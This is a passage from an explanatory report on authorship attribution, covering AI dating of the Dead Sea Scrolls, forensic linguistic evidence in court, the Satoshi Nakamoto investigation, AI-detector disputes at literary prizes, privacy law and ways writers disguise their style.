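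The researchers sampled 30 manuscripts, obtained 27 valid radiocarbon dates, and used 24 of the manuscripts to train Enoch. A neural network first separates the ink from the stained and damaged background in each photograph. A program then measures how the strokes curve and how often certain letter shapes occur. A statistical model converts these measurements into a probability for each possible date between 300 BC and AD 200. The researchers chose a fairly simple statistical model because 24 examples are far too few to train a large network.

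Enoch's dates for material held out of training differed from the radiocarbon dates by an average of 30.7 years, or 27.9 years if small secondary peaks in the radiocarbon results are ignored. These errors are about the same size as Ithaca's, but more informative because radiocarbon dating is a physical measurement. Historians' opinions still played a small part, because when a radiocarbon result had two separate peaks, Popović and colleagues used knowledge of ancient handwriting to decide which to keep.

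One of their checks is less convincing than the tests that left out one sample at a time. They trained Enoch on 62 images and tested it on 13 others from the same 24 manuscripts, and its predictions overlapped with the radiocarbon results by 85%. Some of the test images probably showed handwriting by scribes whose writing was also in the training images, as with the familiar Arabic authors.

Popović and colleagues then used Enoch to date 135 scrolls without radiocarbon dates. Experts in ancient handwriting judged 107 of the dates (79%) realistic, 13 too old and 11 too young, and couldn't decide about the other four. The experts were among the study's authors and knew that the dates were Enoch's. Popović and colleagues compare the 79% with a 5% chance of picking the right 25-year slot at random. That baseline is too low, because an expert who accepts any date in the right century would approve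 20% of random dates. The result is still far above 20%, but a fairer test would have asked outside experts to judge Enoch's dates mixed with others, without knowing which were which.

The radiocarbon results and Enoch's predictions both suggest that many scrolls are older than experts had thought. Experts had dated one common type of script to about 150–50 BC, but the new results allow dates in the first half of the second century BC or slightly earlier. Enoch also dated a copy of Ecclesiastes to the third century BC. Scholars tentatively think the book was written near the end of that century, so Popović and colleagues conclude that the copy dates from the presumed author's time. This conclusion is fragile, because an error of 30 years in either date could put the copy a generation after the author.

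Another scroll, 11Q5, raises the opposite problem. Enoch's estimate for it was after AD 100, but historians generally think people hid the scrolls in these caves before the summer of AD 68. Either this scroll reached its cave later, or Enoch's date is at least 30 years too late.

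## Court evidence and real cases: when an attribution is wrong

Unlike a historian, who can leave the date of a scroll undecided, a court has to reach a verdict. Forensic linguists, who apply the study of language to legal questions, have given evidence about disputed confessions, threats and suicide notes. Before a jury hears their evidence, a judge has to decide whether their methods are reliable enough.

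### What judges ask before admitting the evidence

US federal courts use the Daubert standard, which comes from the 1993 Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. As Mikros explains, the judge considers whether the technique is testable, whether it has been peer-reviewed and published, and what its known or potential error rate is. The judge also considers whether there are standards for applying it and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended this approach to experts who rely on experience more than on laboratory science, such as a linguist who compares letters by reading them closely.

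The Daubert standard sets no maximum error rate, and a rate is useful only if it was measured on texts like those in the case. LambdaG, the grammar model described earlier, was much more accurate on chat logs than on scientific papers, so an expert who quoted its chat-log figure in a dispute over who wrote a paper would mislead the jury.

Judges can also admit only part of an expert's evidence. In a federal case in New Jersey in 2000, the judge let an FBI agent point out similarities between threatening letters and the defendant's known writing, but not say who had written the letters. Linguists disagree about which similarities are good evidence of authorship. Carole Chaski, who measures sentence structure with software, tested several traditional clues and concluded that counts of spelling and grammar mistakes were poor evidence, partly because people who share a dialect make the same mistakes.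 Tim Grant and Kevin Baker replied that Chaski's tests were unreliable and used too narrow a range of writers.

In England and Wales, which have no direct equivalent of Daubert, judges ask whether expert evidence would tell the jury something it doesn't already know, whether the witness is a genuine expert and whether the opinion has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. Since 2014, official directions to the criminal courts have listed points for judges to consider, such as the quality of the expert's data and whether the expert has allowed for uncertainty in the results.

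### How much the evidence should change a jury's mind

Forensic scientists increasingly report the strength of their evidence as a likelihood ratio, which the first section introduced with the *Federalist* papers. In a criminal case, the formula is:

Likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the suspect wrote the text) / P(evidence if someone else wrote it)

The jury's odds change as follows:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

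Suppose any of 100,000 people in a city could have written a blackmail letter, and an expert compares it with one resident's emails and reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000. With no other evidence, the odds that this resident wrote it start at 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 1,000 raises them to about 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. The result depends on the starting odds, as in the company example in the first section. With only ten other equally likely writers, the same ratio would give odds of 100 to 1.

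A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect wrote the letter than if someone else did. It is easy to misstate this as "It is 1,000 times more probable that the suspect wrote the letter than that someone else did", which in the city example would turn a 1% chance into near certainty. For this reason, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* that an expert who tells the court who wrote a text has gone beyond the expert's role. The odds before the linguistic evidence is considered depend on alibis, motives and everything else the jury has heard, which the linguist usually doesn't know.

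The top of the likelihood ratio measures how well the two texts match. The bottom measures how common such a match would be among other possible writers, so it depends on who those writers are. For example, if the suspect and the letter writer both use the spelling "colour", and a third of all possible writers do too, the spelling gives a ratio of about 3. If the writer must be British, nearly all possible writers would use that spelling, and the ratio is close to 1.

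Ghatpande and colleagues list several bodies that support this approach, including the Royal Statistical Society and, since 2021, the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales. English judges have been more cautious about the numbers. In a 2010 case about a shoe print, the Court of Appeal objected to an expert's calculation because the underlying data were too uncertain, and contrasted it with DNA evidence, which has a firm statistical basis. Evidence from writing style is in some ways more like a shoe print than DNA, because no database shows how common each writing habit is in the population.

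### Turning a network's score into a ratio

A neural network's similarity score has to be converted into a likelihood ratio before it can measure the strength of evidence. If LUAR gives two letters a similarity of 0.8, an analyst needs to know how often letters by the same person, and letters by different people, score about 0.8. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, point out that no existing method gave well-calibrated ratios without an extra step based on pairs of texts with known authors.

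The usual extra step fits a straight line:

log(likelihood ratio) = α + β × score

Suppose the known pairs give α = −6 and β = 10. A similarity of 0.6 then gives a logarithm of 0 and a ratio of 1, which favours neither side. A similarity of 0.8 gives a logarithm of 2 and a ratio of about 7. A similarity of 0.5 gives a ratio of about 0.4, which is slightly in the suspect's favour.

The known pairs should resemble the case, which is often hard to arrange. An analyst working on a death threat may find few other threats to compare. The analyst also has to choose how to build the pairs written by different people. They can pair the disputed text with other people's writing, pair the suspect's writing with other people's, or pair other people's texts with each other. Barlow and colleagues warn that these methods can give systematically different ratios, and an expert for the other side can challenge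 the analyst's choice.

Researchers check the ratios with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, on which LambdaG's raw totals did so badly:

Cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

LR is the likelihood ratio the system gave each pair. A ratio of 1 gets a penalty of 1. If two texts share an author, a ratio of 100 gets a penalty of 0.014, while a ratio of 1/100, which is equally strong in the wrong direction, gets 6.7. One such mistake therefore adds more to the total penalty than 450 right answers of the same strength. This is sensible in a courtroom, where a confident mistake could get somebody convicted.

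Ghatpande and colleagues used this measure in a study of Japanese blog posts by 2,287 people, with two posts of about 1,000 characters from each. They combined five counts of style, such as the character that follows each comma, with two neural embeddings. They used different bloggers to train, calibrate and test the system. The best combination scored 0.325, about the same as a system that always favoured the right answer, but only by 4 to 1. Adding the embeddings to the counts made correct ratios stronger and misleading ones weaker. Both posts by each person came from the same blogging service within a single year, so the test doesn't show how well the system would compare a blog post with a ransom note.

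Barlow and colleagues tried to remove the need for known pairs. Long or repetitive texts can make LambdaG's evidence look stronger than it is, so they tested two simple corrections on 15 collections ranging from tweets to academic papers. One correction was based on the length of the text and the other on how much of it is unique. The uniqueness correction beat the usual method in 45% of tests and came within 5% of it in about another 31%. This could make sound ratios available when known pairs are scarce, although the method still needs other people's writing for comparison.

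A suspect's emails may now be partly written by a chatbot, which is another complication for courts. Mikros argues that experts can no longer assume that one person wrote a document without help. The Japanese posts date from 2008 and 2009, so they can't be used to measure how AI editing affects the ratios.

### The rise and fall of CUSUM

British courts have already accepted a technique for identifying authors that turned out not to work. In the late 1980s Andrew Morton, a Scottish minister who had studied the authorship of St Paul's letters, developed a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". The analyst measures each sentence, subtracts the average for the whole text and keeps a running total:

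Running total after sentence r = Σ (measurement of sentence i − average), for i = 1 to r

If four sentences have 10, 20, 15 and 15 words, the average is 15 and the running totals of the differences from it are −5, 0, 0 and 0. The analyst then repeats this for a supposed habit, such as the number of two- and three-letter words in each sentence, and draws one chart over the other. Morton claimed that the two lines stay together if one person wrote the text and separate where somebody else's sentences begin.

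This attracted defence lawyers whose clients said the police had added sentences to their confessions, because the charts needed very little text and a jury could see the result. The lawyers used it in the Court of Appeal in London in 1991, and other courts soon heard similar evidence.

Researchers then tested the method on texts of known authorship. The psychologist David Canter reported in 1992 that it did not reliably separate texts by one author from texts by two, and the statisticians Michael Hilton and David Holmes reached a similarly unfavourable conclusion in 1993. There was no fixed rule for how far apart the lines had to be, so analysts judged by eye, and the gap depended on how they scaled the charts. They could also try several habits and keep the one that seemed most consistent for a given person. Even in a text by one author, a list or a burst of short sentences could separate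 the lines. British courts stopped relying on CUSUM only after hearing it in real cases. Its lack of a known error rate would have been an obvious warning under Daubert's criteria.

Linguists continued to analyse disputed confessions by other methods. The best-known case is Derek Bentley's, whom Britain hanged in 1953. Malcolm Coulthard found the word "then" about once every 58 words in Bentley's statement, compared with once every 930 words in ordinary witnesses' statements and once every 78 in police officers'. This supported Bentley's claim that the statement was partly the work of the police. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1998, mainly because the trial judge had misdirected the jury, so the judgment doesn't confirm the linguistic finding.

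### Attributions that other evidence settled

Outside evidence has confirmed some attributions. In the early 1990s, police in North Carolina asked Chaski to examine a suicide note from a home computer. Chaski concluded that the dead person had not written it and that a roommate probably had. The roommate later confessed.

In the Unabomber case, Mikros notes, twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked the bomber's published manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writing. Each is common, but the combination is rare. When investigators searched the web for documents that contained all twelve, they found only copies of the manifesto. The FBI already had a suspect because Kaczynski's family had recognised his ideas and phrases, and agents then found bomb parts in his cabin. The stylistic comparison therefore involved only one suspect, which is a much easier problem than finding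 an unknown author among a country's population.

The literary scholar Donald Foster is known for one successful attribution and one failed one. In 1996 he named the journalist Joe Klein as the anonymous author of *Primary Colors*, a novel based on Bill Clinton's first presidential campaign. Klein denied it for months before admitting it.

Foster wrongly attributed "A Funeral Elegy", a 1612 poem signed "W.S.", to William Shakespeare. He based his argument on rare words, grammar and other habits, cautiously in 1989 and later with much more confidence. Several major editions of Shakespeare added the poem. Ward Elliott and Robert Valenza, who ran their own computer tests of Shakespeare's style, thought it didn't match. In 2002 the French scholar Gilles Monsarrat showed that the poem had closer parallels in the work of the playwright John Ford, and Foster withdrew the attribution.

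Ford's initials were not W.S., so anyone who took the signature at face value had little reason to consider him. A poem can resemble Shakespeare's work more than that of most poets of the time and still be by somebody else. Comparing a text only with a closed set of candidates can therefore produce a wrong attribution, and a careful scholar with a database made this mistake as easily as a program would.

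Foster also wrote about a living suspect, which can do more harm than a mistake about a dead poet if the attribution is wrong. A 2003 magazine article by Foster linked a former government scientist to the anthrax letters that had killed five people in the United States. The scientist sued and reached a settlement in 2007, and the Justice Department cleared him in 2008.

### Is Adam Back Satoshi Nakamoto?

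Satoshi Nakamoto is the pseudonym of whoever invented Bitcoin, the first successful cryptocurrency. Nakamoto stopped posting about it in 2011. Investigators have put forward more than 100 names. In April 2026 *The New York Times* named Adam Back, a British cryptographer whose 1997 invention Hashcash is part of Bitcoin's design.

*My quest to solve bitcoin's great mystery* (Carreyrou and Freedman, 2026) describes how John Carreyrou suspected Back before comparing his vocabulary with Nakamoto's, because he thought Back looked evasive in a television documentary. He then listed more than 100 of Nakamoto's words and phrases, searched for them in the X posts of a dozen or so familiar suspects, and found that Back had used nearly all of them.

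Carreyrou then asked the computational linguist Florian Cafiero to compare the paper that introduced Bitcoin with academic papers by twelve suspects. Cafiero had previously helped the newspaper identify the people behind the QAnon conspiracy movement. For a wider search, the reporters collected posts from three mailing lists on cryptography and privacy, where more than 34,000 people had posted before Nakamoto appeared. They removed everyone with fewer than ten posts, which left 1,615 people, and then everyone who had never discussed digital money, which left 620.

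| Test | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cafiero's stylometry, first method | 12 | Back closest, with the programmer Hal Finney almost level |
| Cafiero's stylometry, second method | 12 | Other candidates ahead of Back |
| Words without synonyms that Nakamoto also used | 620 | Back first, with 521 |
| Nakamoto's 325 errors with hyphens | 620 | Back shared 67, the next person 38 |
| Filtering by spelling and punctuation habits | 620 | Only Back remained |

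Cafiero considered both of his results inconclusive, and his were the only tests in which a specialist used an established method. Carreyrou explained the failure by saying that Nakamoto could have altered the paper's style to defeat stylometry. That is possible, and Back had written about the problem in 1998. But a writer careful enough to disguise function words might also have altered spelling and hyphens, which the reporters treated as genuine habits.

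The last row of the table is weak evidence, because a filter made of habits that Back is known to share with Nakamoto can't remove Back. BeInCrypto's *NYT May Have Unmasked the Real Satoshi After a 1-Year Probe* lists the habits in the filter, such as British spellings, two spaces between sentences and switching between "e-mail" and "email". Carreyrou had already found many such shared habits by reading Nakamoto's writing alongside more than a thousand of Back's posts.

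It could also single out almost anyone. Suppose we pick one of the 620 people at random and list ten habits that this person shares with Nakamoto, each found in half the group. If the habits are independent, the chance that another person has all ten is 1 in 1,024, so on average fewer than one of the other 619 would pass the filter. Some of the actual habits were much more common. Requiring two spaces between sentences removed only 58 people, so 91% of the group sometimes typed that way. On its own, this habit gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

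The hyphen test is better evidence because the reporters scored all 620 people on the same list of errors, and Back's lead over the second person was large. An AI model helped to compile the list, using the newspaper's style guide to define an error. But the score is a count, which favours people who posted a lot. According to Quartz, Back himself argued that his large archive of posts makes a match with Nakamoto more likely, whoever Nakamoto is. This objection is weaker for the test of words without synonyms, since the people just behind Back had written many more posts than he had.

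Some of the remaining overlap may come from the subject matter. Only eight people on two of the lists had written "proof-of-work" with hyphens as a noun before Nakamoto, and of those only Back had also mentioned WebMoney, an obscure Russian online currency. Only Back and Finney had used the phrase "partial pre-image". These technical terms relate to digital cash and Hashcash. Nakamoto cited Hashcash, so a stranger who had studied Back's work could have picked up his vocabulary. Back attributed the overlap to coincidence and to people with similar experience using similar phrases.

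The reporters could have measured how well the hyphen test works by setting aside some posts by each of the 620 people and checking how often the test matched them to the right person. Without that error rate, nobody can say whether 67 shared errors are strong or weak evidence.

The rest of the case is circumstantial. Back had proposed much of Bitcoin's design on the mailing lists between 1997 and 1999, went quiet on the subject when Bitcoin appeared, and first commented on it publicly six weeks after Nakamoto left. The best evidence against the theory is a set of emails from 2008, produced by Back, in which Nakamoto wrote to him about citing Hashcash. Carreyrou suspects that Back sent them to himself as cover, and reports that Back did not answer requests for the data showing where they came from. This is possible, but it is a convenient way to count the emails in the theory's favor.

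Back denied being Nakamoto more than six times in an interview lasting about two hours. Carreyrou treated one denial, "Clearly I'm not Satoshi, that's my position", as revealing, although Back immediately added that it was also true. Unchained's *NYT Names Adam Back as Satoshi Nakamoto* reports that Back's company, Blockstream, called the story "built on circumstantial interpretation". It also quotes a security researcher who found Back's code very different from Nakamoto's.

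Roberts (2026), in *The New York Times says it found Satoshi Nakamoto*, blames confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what we already believe. He considers another cryptographer, Nick Szabo, a better suspect, partly because that theory doesn't require fake emails. He adds that *Newsweek* named the wrong man in 2014 and that an HBO documentary wrongly named a Canadian developer in 2024. Protos' *Are we done Finding Satoshi?* describes a rival investigation that named Finney as one of two likely candidates. But Finney spelled many words the American way, and he was running a race in April 2009 while Nakamoto was sending emails. Schneier (2026), in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, wrote that the article was convincing, "but it's written to be convincing", and gave no opinion on whether Back is Nakamoto.

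The question remains open. Nakamoto could settle it by using the private key to one of Bitcoin's earliest blocks, but Back can't prove that he doesn't have such a key. Being named as Nakamoto is also dangerous, since Nakamoto is thought to hold about 1.1 million bitcoins and criminals have attacked people for much less. One of Schneier's readers, who had corresponded with Nakamoto, warned that a wrongly named person could face armed robbers demanding keys that don't exist.

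In a more recent case from the same industry, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, confirmed in July 2026 that AI had correctly identified a contribution of his. One correct answer doesn't tell us how often the same method would name the wrong person.

### Writers accused of using AI

In 2026 the most public authorship disputes have been about whether a person wrote a text at all. In May the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove". Readers thought it sounded like AI, and some posted results from the detector Pangram that labelled it 100% AI-written. *What do the Commonwealth Writers Prize AI allegations mean for prizes* (2026) reports that the publisher of *Granta*, which printed the story, asked Claude whether an AI had written it.

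The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month investigating. According to Farook's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026), it avoided AI detectors because it was concerned about uploading unpublished work and did not consider their results conclusive on their own. Instead, it interviewed the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It concluded that none had used AI to write their stories, and then named Nazir the overall winner. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize.

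A similar dispute followed in October, when the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had labelled all of his story AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. The organisers interviewed him and analysed the metadata of his drafts, which can show when a file was created and edited. They cleared him in November (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

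In September an anonymous account on X posted results from the AI-text detector Pangram for a bestselling novel by the Haitian-born Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien. Within days the Goncourt Academy removed the book from the shortlist for France's most prestigious literary prize. *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* (de Vignemont, 2026) reports that other detectors gave conflicting results and that Orélien insists he wrote the novel himself. The person behind the account turned out to be a conservative columnist, who said he had worked with four others.

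Pangram's maker estimates that the tool wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000, and the tests described earlier also found very few false positives on older English documents. At that rate, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 20 winners of fiction prizes would be about 1 in 500. Yet two prizes have cleared flagged winners in one year. If both reviews were right, there are two likely explanations. Pangram may make more mistakes on literary prose from the Caribbean and southern Africa than on the texts in its tests. Or readers may have checked thousands of stories and publicised only the flagged ones, in which case a few false alarms would be expected.

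The reviews could be wrong too, but they looked at how the writers produced the stories, which a detector can't do. For this reason, John Edward DeMicoli, another Commonwealth winner, argued that documents deserve far more weight than detector scores, according to WhosWho.mt's *Documentary evidence carries far greater weight*. However, an honest writer who throws away their drafts would have little evidence of this kind.

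NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the authors accused in this year's prize scandals were nonwhite, which has raised questions about bias. The bias could be in the software, in the choice of whom to check or in both. Testing every entry would remove bias in the choice of whom to check, but it would produce more false alarms. Testing all 7,806 entries to the Commonwealth prize with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would carry a 54% chance of flagging at least one honest writer.

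### Why these cases can't provide an error rate

We can't calculate an error rate from famous attributions, because the cases we hear about are an unusual selection and outside evidence settles very few of them.

Accuracy measured only on settled cases can be misleading. Suppose investigators make 200 attributions and 100 are right. Twenty of the correctly named writers admit authorship, alibis disprove five of the wrong attributions, and the other 175 are never settled. Among the settled cases, 20 of 25 attributions are right, or 80%, although the true figure is 50%. Different assumptions could just as easily make the methods look worse than they are. Denials don't help much, because wrongly named people deny authorship, and so do many rightly named ones, as Klein did.

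Investigators also tend to keep quiet about failures. A journalist whose analysis points to nobody usually has no story, and writers whom Claude failed to recognise had little reason to say so. *The New York Times* did publish Cafiero's inconclusive results, but Quartz's summary of the investigation mentions only the three analyses that favoured Back. The search for Nakamoto is unusual because so many of the failures are public, with at least 99 of the first 100 names wrong if Nakamoto is one person.

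Court verdicts don't reliably show whether a linguist's attribution was right, because most cases contain other evidence. A jury may also convict partly because it believed the linguist, in which case the verdict isn't an independent check.

Error rates therefore have to come from texts whose authors the researchers already know and that resemble the case as closely as possible. Investigators could also make real cases more informative by writing down their method and every name it produces before they look for confirmation, then publishing the list whether or not it is newsworthy.

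## Privacy, the law and protections for anonymous writers

A defendant can hire an expert to dispute evidence about writing style, but someone whose unsigned post a stranger has pasted into an AI model may never learn that anyone tried to identify them, or that the answer was wrong.

### Who is at risk

Desai and colleagues warn that whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse may depend on anonymity for their safety, and that reviewers could face retaliation from researchers whose papers they rejected. A model is unlikely to recognise the writing of an office worker who has published nothing, but the worker's employer has years of emails to compare with an anonymous complaint. An abusive former partner knows facts that no search engine has, and may recognise the writer from a post that would reveal almost nothing to a stranger.

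Research participants rely on others to protect their anonymity, and that protection can weaken with time. In Li's test on Anthropic's interviews, the agent also matched a seventh scientist with high confidence. Li didn't count that match because the scientist's project still seemed to be awaiting publication. But the agent had found earlier papers by a very similar team, and Li thinks identification is probable, especially once the paper appears.

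A wrong attribution harms someone who has nothing to do with the text. If a company blames the wrong employee for a leak, that employee may lose their job, and the real author has to choose between staying silent and confessing. Tests by Wyss and Overdorf suggest that the person wrongly named may often share the author's background.

In *StegoStylo*, Dilworth (2026) argues that fear of being identified can by itself deter people from speaking out. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect, and Dilworth states that the paper is meant to amplify concern about stylometry.

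### Legitimate uses

Identifying a writer can also protect people. Linguists have helped investigators with threats, a faked suicide note and the Unabomber's manifesto. Dilworth lists other uses, including checking for plagiarism, filtering phishing emails and detecting early signs of dementia or depression.

Stylometry can also expose networks of fake accounts. If a company posts 40 glowing reviews under 40 names, the reviews probably have only a few writers. A verification tool can compare the accounts and flag groups that seem to share an author, and the review site can then check whether those accounts also share login times or payment details. The site never has to learn anyone's legal name. The comparison won't work well if the company has a chatbot write each review in a different style. The tool could also link a person's main account to a second one they use to ask about an illness.

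The uses that are easiest to defend also tend to have the most favourable base rates. Police comparing a death threat with the emails of two suspects are far less likely to accuse an innocent person than a company looking for one critic among all its employees.

### When a text is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A text can therefore become personal data because identification gets cheaper. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested cost $1 to $4 per account, for work that would take a person hours. A forum archive that a university could reasonably treat as anonymous in 2015 may be personal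 data now. Dilworth quotes Patergianakis and Limniotis, who similarly argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to consider a user's data anonymous if stylometry can identify the user by reasonable means.

In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, partly because they reflect how the candidate thinks. In September 2025 it ruled on a case in which the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing EU banks, had sent comments by a bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The court held that an opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it, but that whether coded comments are personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient could reasonably find out who wrote them. The case didn't involve stylometry, but a recipient with a model that can recognise the writers would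 find it harder to argue that the comments are anonymous.

The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, so someone who asks a chatbot who wrote an anonymous post, out of curiosity, and tells nobody is probably exempt. Posting the answer publicly would normally end that exemption. A company needs a legal basis for such a search and usually has to inform the people concerned. Journalists have some exemptions, which vary by country.

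A 2019 EU directive gives whistleblowers extra protection. It requires organisations to keep secret the identity of a person who reports wrongdoing, and any information from which others could deduce it. That could include the wording of the report, because if a manager forwards the original text to the department it accuses, people there could compare it with their colleagues' other writing.

### Profiling, sensitive traits and biometric data

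Under the GDPR, profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things about a person, such as their health, interests or location. A model's guess at a blogger's age and home town would count as profiling if the blogger is identifiable. People can object to some profiling. With some exceptions, they also have a right not to face decisions that affect them significantly and are made solely by a machine. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By analogy, an employer who dismissed someone mainly because of an authorship score might be breaking the law even if a manager signed the dismissal letter.

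Stricter rules cover sensitive traits, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, even when those traits are only inferred. In 2022 the court held that publishing the name of an official's partner can fall under these rules, because the name can indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the rules apply whether or not the revealed information is correct. A company that wrongly inferred depression from someone's posts therefore couldn't use the error as a defense.

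Writing style is probably not biometric data under the EU AI Act. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A style embedding arguably fits this definition, because it turns a habit into numbers that help to recognise a person, and Nini and colleagues call grammar a "behavioral biometric" in the title of their paper. But the Act's own examples are features such as the face, voice, gait and typing rhythm. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission also said that software which infers emotions from written text does not use biometric data, while software that infers them from keystrokes does. That example concerned emotions, however, so it may not apply to identifying authors.

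Whether writing style counts as biometric data matters because the EU AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. If it doesn't count, the ban doesn't cover a system that infers religion from forum posts, and the GDPR is the main constraint. The Act separately classes some police systems as high-risk, including those that profile people or assess the reliability of evidence. Attribution tools could fall into this category.

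In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and the AI Act in its Digital Omnibus package. One change would write the EU Court of Justice's 2025 approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject that change. Another would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk police systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. Lawmakers may have adopted some of these changes since this report was written.

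### Anonymous speech in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but the First Amendment protects anonymous speech from the government. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court cited the *Federalist* papers as the most famous example of the tradition of anonymous political writing.

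Anonymous critics also have some protection from private lawsuits. A company that wants to sue a critic usually has to ask a court to make the website hand over its records. Since a 2001 New Jersey case, *Dendrite v. Doe*, many courts have first required the company to try to notify the critic and to show that its case has some merit.

These safeguards apply only when somebody needs a court's help. An investigator who asks an AI model for the name needs no subpoena, so the critic gets no warning and no judge considers whether the case has merit. The critic's remedies mostly come after the harm. A wrongly named person may be able to sue for defamation, and Illinois law lets victims sue over doxxing (the malicious publication of personal information). California's privacy law covers inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone, but it exempts much publicly available information,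 which may include many forum posts.

### Rewriting a text with AI

Writers who can't rely on the law can try to disguise their texts. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the meaning. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the author. The table gives the percentage of authors named correctly, averaged over the two rewrites.

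| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six people | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Signed journal reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Research papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Rewriting cut correct identifications by more than half for private reviews, but cut Opus 5.5's by only about a tenth for papers. This is probably because a rewritten paper keeps its subject, argument and citations. The large drop for private reviews is based on only six people, and accuracy on the journal reviews fell much less. Rewriting also did little to protect writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, which correctly attributed 32 of their 34 stories before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after.

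The researchers didn't test the strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on rewritten texts. It identified who wrote 31% of the original Reddit comments. If rewriting reduced its correct answers by the same proportion as Opus 5.5's, it would still identify the writers of about 19%, more than Opus 5.5 managed on the originals.

A writer can also ask a language model to change the specific features that identify them. Zhang and Zhang had GPT-4.1 explain which features their system had used to identify the author of a news article, then used that explanation as instructions for a rewrite. The system's F1 score for picking out articles by one targeted reporter fell from 0.83 to 0.76 after ordinary paraphrasing and to 0.56, close to guessing, after the guided rewrite. When the system searched a database for the author, the right name was among its top three for 15.6% of the original articles, 3.5% of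 the paraphrased ones and 1.2% of the guided rewrites.

These results are probably optimistic, because the same system supplied the rewriting instructions and tried to identify the author. Another system might rely on clues that the rewrite didn't remove. Zhang and Zhang used embeddings to check that the meaning had survived, but this might miss a wrong date or figure. Guided rewriting also requires writers to work out beforehand which features of their writing could identify them.

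Using an online chatbot to rewrite a text carries a risk, because the company that runs the chatbot receives the original. Dilworth recommends translation software that works offline. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines services that pass people's questions to a chatbot without revealing who asked them. The AI company still receives the wording and might recognise the writer from it. Several rewriting tools, including one built to scrub such questions, had a negligible effect on whether the writers could be identified.

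### Disguise by hand, and invisible characters

People can also disguise their own style. In *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt asked people with no training in stylometry to hide their style or imitate someone else's. When participants hid their style, four attribution methods did no better than random guessing. The imitations fooled the methods up to 67% of the time, depending on the method, although participants spent little time on them. Machine translation did not hide the author effectively. The results were encouraging for anonymous writers, but the methods measured only style.

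Dilworth inserted invisible characters into words. The words look the same to a reader, but a program that counts function words no longer finds them. In a test on a nine-word sentence, a verification program gave a score of 0.91 when two words contained such a character and 0.22 when three did. Dilworth concludes that altering at least a third of the words seems to hide the author.

The evidence for this is very weak. The test used altered copies of a single nine-word sentence, while older stylometric methods often need thousands of words. In a separate test of Dilworth's full set of disguises, the same program scored the wrong author higher than the real one (0.84 against 0.51) even for an undisguised text, so its failure to recognise the disguised text shows little. Dilworth didn't test a language model, and an investigator could delete the invisible characters before running any analysis.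 Anyone who noticed them would learn that the writer had something to hide.

### Removing the facts

To stay anonymous against a system that searches the web, a writer mainly needs to hide identifying facts. Wen and Li tested ways of doing this on 143 of their 822 simulated interviews. At least one of twelve systems had already solved each of these 143. The table shows how often, on average, the systems still named the right person.

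| Change to the interviews | Characters changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Software masks names of people, places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same, plus paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A trained model finds revealing passages and software paraphrases them | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| A trained model finds revealing passages and software deletes them | 2.64% | 35.1% |
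| A model replaces true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

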